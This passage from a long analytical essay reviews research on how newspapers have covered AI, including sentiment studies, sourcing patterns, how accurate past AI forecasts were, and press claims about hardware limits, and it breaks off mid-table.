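In *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Korneeva and Salge studied the same newspaper over a longer period, 1980 to 2020, but with a cruder measure of tone. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and six related terms, such as "machine learning", and kept the 2,543 articles that used them at least twice. Software then counted the positive and negative words in each article, using a standard list of each.

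On average, 5.2% of an article's words were positive and 2.3% were negative. Neither share showed a lasting trend, though positive words were slightly more common around 2000. About 80% of the articles date from 2015 to 2020, so the averages mainly describe those years.

A word count is weak evidence of what an article says about AI. The positive list includes words beginning with "improve" and "opportun", so the sentence "Improved systems could create opportunities for fraud" would count as having two positive words even though it is a warning. Korneeva and Salge also did not score articles on other subjects, so their figures of 5.2% positive and 2.3% negative don't show whether AI coverage was unusually favourable or typical of the New York Times.

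They also quote articles that show swings in mood missing from the averages. In March 1986 the newspaper reported that machines able to "see" were finally ready for American factories. Two years later, under the headline "Setbacks for Artificial Intelligence", it described companies whose hopes had collapsed. In 2005 it recalled that computer scientists had avoided the term artificial intelligence "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers".

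In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) examined technologists' complaint that negative coverage, illustrated with pictures from the Terminator films, is to blame for public worry about AI. They called this belief "Terminator Syndrome". They ran Google's sentiment software on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative.

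Their result counts against the complaint, but it does not establish that the coverage was hopeful. Sentiment software scores the emotional tone of language, and a reporter can describe mass surveillance in calm prose. Fast and Horvitz used human readers partly because they thought ordinary sentiment analysis misses optimism about the future.

Studies of other outlets from the same period had broadly similar findings. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, an overview from the German research institute CAIS, describes reporting on AI as generally positive, optimistic and focused on benefits. It cites research published before ChatGPT, including the studies by Fast and Horvitz and by Chuan and colleagues.

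### Was AI a special case?

A lead of two or three to one is hard to interpret without knowing how journalists treat other technologies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2017) analysed 250 articles about technology in general, published in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post between 1986 and 2013. ITIF is an American think tank that argues against what it considers unwarranted regulation of technology.

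The think tank ITIF found that coverage in the 1980s and early 1990s was mostly favourable and focused on economic and military advantages. Over time, it reports, more articles described harm to face-to-face contact, the environment and employment, or technology that had not worked as promised. The sample was about three articles per newspaper per year, enough to detect a broad shift but not to tell when it happened. ITIF also had an interest in the result, because it blames pessimistic coverage for bad policy.

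If ITIF and Fast and Horvitz are both right, the press became gloomier about technology in general while its view of AI stayed fairly steady. One possible reason is that few readers knowingly used anything called AI for most of those years. Journalists wrote about what AI might do, while complaints about privacy and isolation were about phones, websites and other products people already had at home.

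A separate study of American technology news also suggests that the press treated AI unusually kindly. The Pew Research Center (2010) looked for four positive themes, such as technology making life more productive, and four negative ones, such as technology replacing human contact. In stories with any of these themes, positive and negative messages were about equally common, whereas Fast and Horvitz found that positive coverage of AI outnumbered negative coverage by two or three to one. The comparison is only suggestive because Pew counted themes and Fast and Horvitz used ratings.

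News in general has also become gloomier. Rozado's *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines* reports that negative sentiment increased between 2000 and 2019 across 23 million headlines, on all subjects, from 47 outlets popular in the United States. A rise in negative headlines about AI over the same period may therefore reflect a change in headline writing rather than in opinions of AI. Researchers can separate the two by comparing AI articles with other articles from the same newspapers and years, as two researchers did for 2022 to 2024.

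### The year before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, all of which mentioned AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students coded the articles for 40 variables. Their agreement generally met a strict standard, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.80.

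Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. In the remaining 17%, neither did. The narrow lead for benefits came entirely from one newspaper:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The Wall Street Journal supplied nearly half of the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, the totals would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs. In the other two newspapers combined, costs led benefits by 46% to 34%.

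These drawbacks were mostly mundane. More than half of all articles (53%) mentioned AI's shortcomings, about a quarter mentioned problems of power and regulation, and another quarter mentioned bias and inequality. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, meaning promises of something revolutionary, and for disappointment, meaning complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. The New York Times, for example, presented IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, as a lesson in hubris. Some articles even described AI's slow progress as a good thing because it preserved jobs.

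About 90% of the articles focused on the present. Journalists compared the present with the future in 41% of articles, and in those they usually expected improvement. They thus commonly presented AI as a flawed technology that would get better, much as New Scientist's contributors had in the 1960s.

That year also fell during a lull in coverage. The three newspapers' output on AI had peaked in 2019 and then declined, before surging in 2023 after ChatGPT's release, so the tone of that one year can't be taken as typical of the years before or after it.

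### Coverage since ChatGPT

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen compared coverage of AI in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument that the newspapers did more than promote AI. Reporters were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT, but they also compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, and described governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it.

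According to Magalhães and Smit, the three newspapers all assumed that AI's impact was unavoidable, even though its direction was uncertain. Rating coverage from positive to negative misses this assumption, because an enthusiast and a pessimist can both treat AI as inevitable. Magalhães argues that the assumption served the interests of large technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse the technology.

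*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came from the same search but had a different main subject, and served as a comparison group. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each article positive, neutral or negative.

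Piper and Pearman report most of the predicted negative shares in the table, and the other shares follow from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Articles | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, about AI | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| North America, comparison group | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| China, about AI | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| India, about AI | 14% | 27% | 58% |
| Middle East, about AI | 15% | 28% | 58% |

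In North America, negative articles about AI outnumbered positive ones by about four to three, while elsewhere positive articles outnumbered negative ones by about four to one. The North American newspapers were the three in Vicsek and colleagues' study plus Canada's Globe and Mail. The Chinese sample was the South China Morning Post and the state-run China Daily, so it poorly represents what most people in China read.

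In North America, journalists appear to have written about AI more neutrally than about other subjects, but not more favourably. AI articles were less often negative than the comparison articles (33.1% against 40.8%), but also less often positive. The ratio of positive to negative articles was almost the same in both groups, at 0.74 and 0.70, and the difference was not statistically significant.

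This comparison has a problem because the comparison group consisted of articles that mentioned AI in passing or where the search had picked up something else, such as "Air India". The tone questions that Piper and Pearman print asked the models how a story represented AI, and they print no separate question for this group. If the models answered the same question for both groups, many of the comparison scores describe how AI was portrayed in stories that barely mentioned it, if at all.

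The researchers also had the models write a one-sentence moral for each story and reduce it to a few keywords. Morals from North American stories more often involved scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while those from elsewhere more often involved development, prosperity and cooperation. North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for tone. They conclude that the general negativity of North American news largely explains its caution about AI.

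The adjustment cannot establish this, because an article that represents AI negatively will usually also have a cautionary moral about AI. The two measures overlap, so adjusting for one removes much of the other. The cautionary keywords also include "trust", "security" and "responsibility", so a cheerful article about trustworthy software could count as a warning. The theory of general negativity is still plausible, partly because Rozado's headlines show the same tendency across all subjects.

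### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict one another because they measured different things:

| Study | Coverage | What they measured | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986–2016 | Articles, from readers' ratings of paragraphs | Two to three times the unfavourable number | – |
| Korneeva and Salge | New York Times, 1980–2020 | Words on two lists | 5.2% | 2.3% |
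| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American dailies, 2021–2022 | Articles led by benefits or costs | 46% | 37% |
| Piper and Pearman | Four North American dailies, 2022–2024 | Portrayal of AI, labelled by language models | 25% | 33% |

Even the date when coverage took off depends on what researchers count. In the same newspaper, Fast and Horvitz saw a sharp rise from 2009, while Korneeva and Salge put it around 2015. Fast and Horvitz counted any article with even one relevant paragraph, including paragraphs about robots, while Korneeva and Salge required at least two uses of their search terms. Passing mentions of AI probably became common several years before articles mainly about it did.

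Headlines can also give a different picture from whole articles. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) summarises a large study of headlines from around the world, in which most were neutral but more were negative than positive. By contrast, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reports that 66% of articles about generative AI, which produces text and images, were neutral and 28% were positive. That leaves at most 6% negative, far below the 33% that Piper and Pearman found in North America.

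The choice of outlets explains some of this gap. In the generative AI study, local and specialised American outlets were more positive than other groups, while Piper and Pearman's North American sample contained only large dailies. Political leaning matters too. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that, across 7,840 articles, liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried more about social bias. Coverage also became more negative after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 made journalists more alert to discrimination.

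Coverage also varies by country. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), only 19.1% of 91,930 English-language articles mentioned negative impacts of AI. Chuan and colleagues' figure for risks in American newspapers was more than twice as high, partly because it included technical shortcomings. Nearly a quarter of the larger sample came from India, where coverage is more favourable, and the search terms used to collect it included "virtual reality" and "speech recognition", topics that seldom prompt warnings.

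Differences in how studies define tone are harder to correct for. Vicsek and colleagues count shortcomings against AI, so they treat an article about a medical program that makes too many mistakes as negative. An article about a program powerful enough to frighten its makers may count as progress, danger or both. A single scale from positive to negative gives the same rating to a reader who thinks AI is useless and one who thinks it is lethal, even though they disagree about much else, including whether anyone needs to prepare for it.

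American coverage of AI probably became more negative, but the size of the change is unknown because none of the studies in the table applied one method to the years on both sides of 2021. The New York Times offers the best comparison because the outlet stays the same. Fast and Horvitz found a hopeful majority up to 2016, and five years later Vicsek and colleagues found slightly more articles led by costs than by benefits. Korneeva and Salge's word counts, however, show no change up to 2020. Either the change came later or, more probably, the word lists were too crude to detect it. Piper and Pearman's sample ends in September 2024, so it doesn't reflect the events of the last two years.

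### Who gets quoted

Journalists rely on sources to explain new technology, and the people who know most about an AI product are often the ones selling it. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. People from industry made up 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities.

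ITIF had found the same pattern in coverage of technology in general, with claims about benefits tending to come from companies and claims about problems from government and civil society. The two organisations disagree about which group deserves more scepticism. ITIF is concerned about the critics' growing presence, while the Reuters Institute is concerned that the press repeats companies' claims too readily.

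Vicsek and colleagues found that an article's tone varied with the sources it cited. Of their 208 articles, 155 cited someone who worked for a company, 35 cited a politician or government source and eight cited an activist. Benefits dominated in 51% of the articles with a company source and 14% of those with a government source. Drawbacks dominated in seven of the eight articles that cited activists. Former employees of technology companies also tended to appear in critical articles. One was Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her.

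Whether a source worked for a company turned out to be less informative than whether the source had a stake in the product under discussion. A university scientist describing her own system has a reputation to build and grants to win, so the researchers classed her as an invested party along with the company's sales director:

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
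|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people with no such stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that cited only people with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to suggest a brighter future as articles that cited only people without one. Outright hype was rare and tended to come from industry sources, often in just one or two sentences of an otherwise sober article.

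Quoting vendors may make articles more hopeful, but some of the difference in tone probably comes from the choice of story, so adding another source might not balance an article. Reporters call the company when they cover a product launch and a lawyer when they cover a wrongful arrest, and each article would have had much of its tone before anyone was quoted. Vicsek and colleagues did not compare articles that covered the same event but quoted different sources, which would help separate the two explanations.

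Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the technology, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. In these critical articles, the journalists put their own objections beside the vendor's claims. There were only 52 such single-perspective articles across three newspapers, so the percentages are based on small numbers.

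## How accurate were the forecasts of thinking machines that the press carried?

The best-known forecasts of thinking machines from the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early. Between 2022 and 2025, many careful forecasters instead expected slower progress than occurred, especially in mathematics.

### Turning a claim into a forecast

To test a forecast, a researcher needs an event, a date and preferably a probability. Press claims about AI seldom supply all three. Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and their co-authors complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, but learned little, partly because many were too vague to judge.

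A headline such as "Thinking machines are just around the corner" gives neither a deadline nor a way to recognise a thinking machine, so a grader has to supply both. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend identifying the part of a claim that events could prove false. They warn graders not to use this step to exaggerate claims they dislike or weaken claims they favour.

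Professional forecasters specify in advance what would make a forecast count as correct. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the solution of each of these seven famous mathematical problems since 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. No newspaper would print all these conditions, but without them two readers can disagree about whether the same forecast came true.

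A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a question the institute asked in 2022, which was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, had given it 2.3%.

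| Forecaster | Probability | Score, given that it happened | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.023 | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 0.086 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Somebody who tossed a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The coin-tosser scores better on this question, but one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. A good forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to each of many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen, so graders average scores over many questions.

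The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p, so exaggeration worsens the expected score. People who talk to reporters face no such penalty, and a bold prediction may get them quoted.

Famous quotations are also a biased sample of what people expected. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast AI would progress towards human-level machines. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, offered to bet on what an IBM computer would eventually be able to read. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce was right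 to doubt, but he gave no date, so nobody compiling forecasts can count him as a success.

The same bias appears in later data. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares people who volunteered a public prediction of human-level AI with similar people who answered surveys. Those surveyed tended to give dates about a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a gap.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

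On 14 November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to advise managers and generals, that machines could already think, learn and create. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* in the researchers' professional journal. In it, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

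The chess forecast failed. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) points out that IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, 30 years after the deadline. Simon and Newell gave no probability for the forecast. If "will" means certainty, it gets the worst possible Brier score, and if they privately meant a 60% chance, it gets 0.36. AI had certainly proved important new theorems by 2026, nearly 60 years after the deadline. The music forecast is hard to grade because nobody specified which critics had to approve.

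Simon never conceded that his forecasts had failed. In an email exchange about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in an equivalent position. He had a point that machines were progressing in the direction he predicted. But he had given a deadline of "within ten years", and a forecast is hard to prove wrong if its deadline can be dropped afterwards.

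In another much-quoted line, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser argues that writers exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to explain that people would keep an advantage in some jobs, such as those that require face-to-face service. This context softens his forecast about employment. But it does little to support his claim about capability, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine can also do, and in 1980 machines could not do most human work.

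The most notorious forecast in the popular press appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. In "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article about a research robot, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would reach genius level. The forecast is unusually easy to grade because it gave a range of dates. No such machine existed by 1978, the end of that range.

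Minsky denied the quotation. Muehlhauser collected the evidence, which includes histories that describe an angry rebuttal from Minsky at the time and a later interview in which he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said Darrach had described it hurrying from office to office, although the team never demonstrated anything for him. Much of this testimony comes from people the article embarrassed, but some of Darrach's errors are easy to check. He misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

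Minsky's undisputed statements were optimistic too. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take between four and 400 years, but the earliest example Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981.

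*Life* printed the forecast whether or not Minsky made it, so the forecast counts against the accuracy of the press, but it is poor evidence of what experts believed. Darrach himself reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable wishful and commonly said they would need 15 years, and that many computer scientists dismissed talk of autonomous machines as hoopla.

Some business coverage was more careful during the next boom, in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough", but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Two years later the same writer warned that systems able to outperform human experts routinely would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests". The writer gave no date, so the warning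 has no Brier score, but the industry's disappointments in the late 1980s confirmed it.

### What the collections of forecasts show

To get beyond anecdotes, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

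Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert and non-expert forecasts were indistinguishable. They also tested and rejected a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

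The conclusion about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data had no column for expertise. The 2012 paper had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. It therefore counted some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and blamed a miscommunication about what his coding meant.

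Armstrong then recalculated the results by occupation. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim to build machines with broad human-level ability, gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers:

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
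| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the data undermine the claim that a forecaster's background makes no difference, and they suggest that a reporter could get a very different date by asking an AGI researcher instead of another AI specialist.

The cluster of forecasts about twenty years ahead partly remained after the correction. It shows only that forecasters favour that distance, not that AI is always twenty years away, as sceptics claim. A 2012 forecast that placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead was for 2028 to 2037, and those years have not arrived.

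AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys entered as if they were one person's prediction, and other doubtful entries from the database, leaving 65 predictions. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait for AI shorter than the median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the probability of this would have been about (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Early forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic, at least among people who published dates.

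Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was about useful commercial products rather than human-level machines. He calls his review non-systematic, and he based its main conclusions on judgement rather than counts.

He criticizes the database more concretely, noting that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992. Neither review sampled newspaper or magazine articles, so neither can establish what share of the press's forecasts came true.

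### Forecasts that were too slow

The 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated not only the Olympiad result but also language models' scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

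In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded a later set of forecasts, including his own. The table shows some of his comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematical problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematical problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
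| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

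Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his view. But he reports his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Press forecasts were least accurate about mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the main results of 2026. In May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which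 is about the distribution of prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts the proof at about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it had passed several independent checks by the day after the announcement.

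Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem in 2012 as an example of an event whose date nobody could predict, because it depended on insight rather than steady work. They took the problem's age as a hint that a solution was probably not close, and the solution came 14 years later.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) has a headline as breathless as those about ENIAC, but it was accurate. Much of the calmer coverage had proved too cautious. When the institute's expert panel published its first results in November 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* brought its slower forecasts to general readers. The median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Gizmodo's headline concerned superintelligence by 2030, so it cannot be judged yet,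 and the article did warn that AI is hard to forecast. Other reporters in these years wrote that a shortage of chips or data had stalled progress.

Outright dismissals were less accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The 17 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. That question sets a stricter test, since it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. People still dispute how much human mathematicians contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution.

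The rules for resolving a forecasting question can make a forecaster look more or less accurate than he was. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, gave only a 2% chance that the Millennium question would resolve as "yes" by 2027, because the Clay institute requires a two-year wait. A solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so he should earn an almost perfect score of 0.0004 even though AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. The panel's median for 2030 was about 20%, and Mayland suspects that the same rules lowered it. The researchers' estimate of 2054 is clearer evidence of error, because a wait of a few years cannot explain a 28-year gap.

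De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Riemann result counts as a proof, because a proof should give people understanding. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't make the forecasts of slow progress more accurate, since those were about whether AI would solve such problems. The objection also doesn't apply to every result. In October, human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

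### Did each period err in one direction?

Nearly all forecasts published before the first AI winter gave dates that were too early. Researchers were more divided. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, more than half expected human-level machines within 50 years, which was too optimistic, but only 27% expected them within 20, the answer closest to the timetable in *Life*. During the boom of the 1980s, the typical error was to expect too much of expert systems, and few people published dates for anything more ambitious.

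AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* finds that AI progressed faster than the researchers in that large survey predicted in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics. Grading the forecasts involves some guesswork because, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes in its milestone-by-milestone review of the same survey, it is hard to say exactly when AI first achieved something.

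From 2022 to 2025, researchers and superforecasters expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, while the boldest public figures often expected them too soon. The direction of the error therefore depended on whom a reporter asked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it had graded by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

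Counting forecasts as hits or misses treats one that comes true six months late the same as one that comes true thirty years late. Todd looked at the size of the errors and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

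## What has the press said about the limits of hardware, and was it right?

Journalists, and scientists who write for the press, have warned that machines cannot think because computers are too slow, too small or use too much electricity. They have also promised that faster computers will soon make machines think. Engineers could prove the warning wrong by removing the limit, or programmers could do so by finding a way round it. The promise fails if the faster computers arrive and still cannot think.

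Most of the warnings described the computers of their day fairly accurately but underestimated how much engineers would improve them. Engineers usually did build the promised computers, but for decades those machines lacked the intelligence that had been promised.

This account is based on examples rather than counts, because content analysts seem not to have coded hardware limits as a category. Fast and Horvitz counted complaints about lack of progress, whatever the cause. Opgenhaffen sorted articles on AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020, and found work, art and education to be the most prominent topics. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis on 300 articles from three American newspapers, includes "AI Boom vs. Bubble" and "Environmental Impact" among its eight frames. Stories about data centres could fall under either.

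The nearest thing to a count of press warnings about hardware limits comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024), which ran a topic model on 3,560 articles from 13 online outlets. It placed 55 of them (1.5%) under "Hardware". But that topic's typical words were "Intel", "AMD" and "processor", and the paper grouped it under products, next to mobile phones, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the press warned that a lack of processors was holding AI back. Without a count of those warnings, nobody can tell how common they were in any decade, and the examples that people remember are probably the ones that look foolish now.

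### Vacuum tubes and slow computers

In 1951, Louis Ridenour gave an early warning about the limits of hardware. *Imagining the thinking machine* recounts his calculation that cooling a skyscraper-sized brain of vacuum tubes would take the full flow of Niagara Falls.

Ridenour was, if anything, too generous. At one tube for each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, his machine would have needed as many tubes as nearly six million ENIACs. But his calculation applied only to tubes, and engineers soon replaced those with transistors. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the amount of computing a given sum could buy rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980.

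AI researchers saw little of this improvement. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that when he first estimated the brain's power in the 1970s, the computers available to them had run at about a million instructions per second for 20 years, and they stayed at that speed for another 15. He estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second, a million times more. People at the time thought this estimate "horribly pessimistic".

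If Moravec was even roughly right, the famous optimists of the 1950s and 1960s had far too little computing power. Magazines usually promised that progress would remove present limits. That was reasonable for computers in general, but by his estimate the writers expected AI to benefit far too soon.

### Lighthill's case against faster computers

The main rival explanation is that researchers lacked good methods, and that faster computers would not have made up for this. Its most influential advocate was the British applied mathematician James Lighthill. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British science, asked him for a personal review of AI. He was willing to forecast technology himself, and in 1964 he wrote an article on aviation for New Scientist's series "The World in 1984".

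The council published Lighthill's report in 1973. Lighthill wrote that discoveries in AI had not produced "the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field. The government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI research at most British universities. In May 1973, Lighthill debated Donald Michie, John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the debate.

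Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, which mostly meant building robots. He found some success in automation, but only where programmers had supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow task. He judged the robot work a failure. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.

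Suppose a robot has to plan a sequence of steps and can choose among ten actions at each one. There are 10 × 10 = 100 possible plans with two steps, and 10ⁿ with n steps. The table shows how long a computer would need to check every plan.

| Steps in the plan | 10 choices per step, 1 million plans checked per second | 10 choices per step, 1 trillion plans checked per second | 3 choices per step, 1 million plans checked per second |
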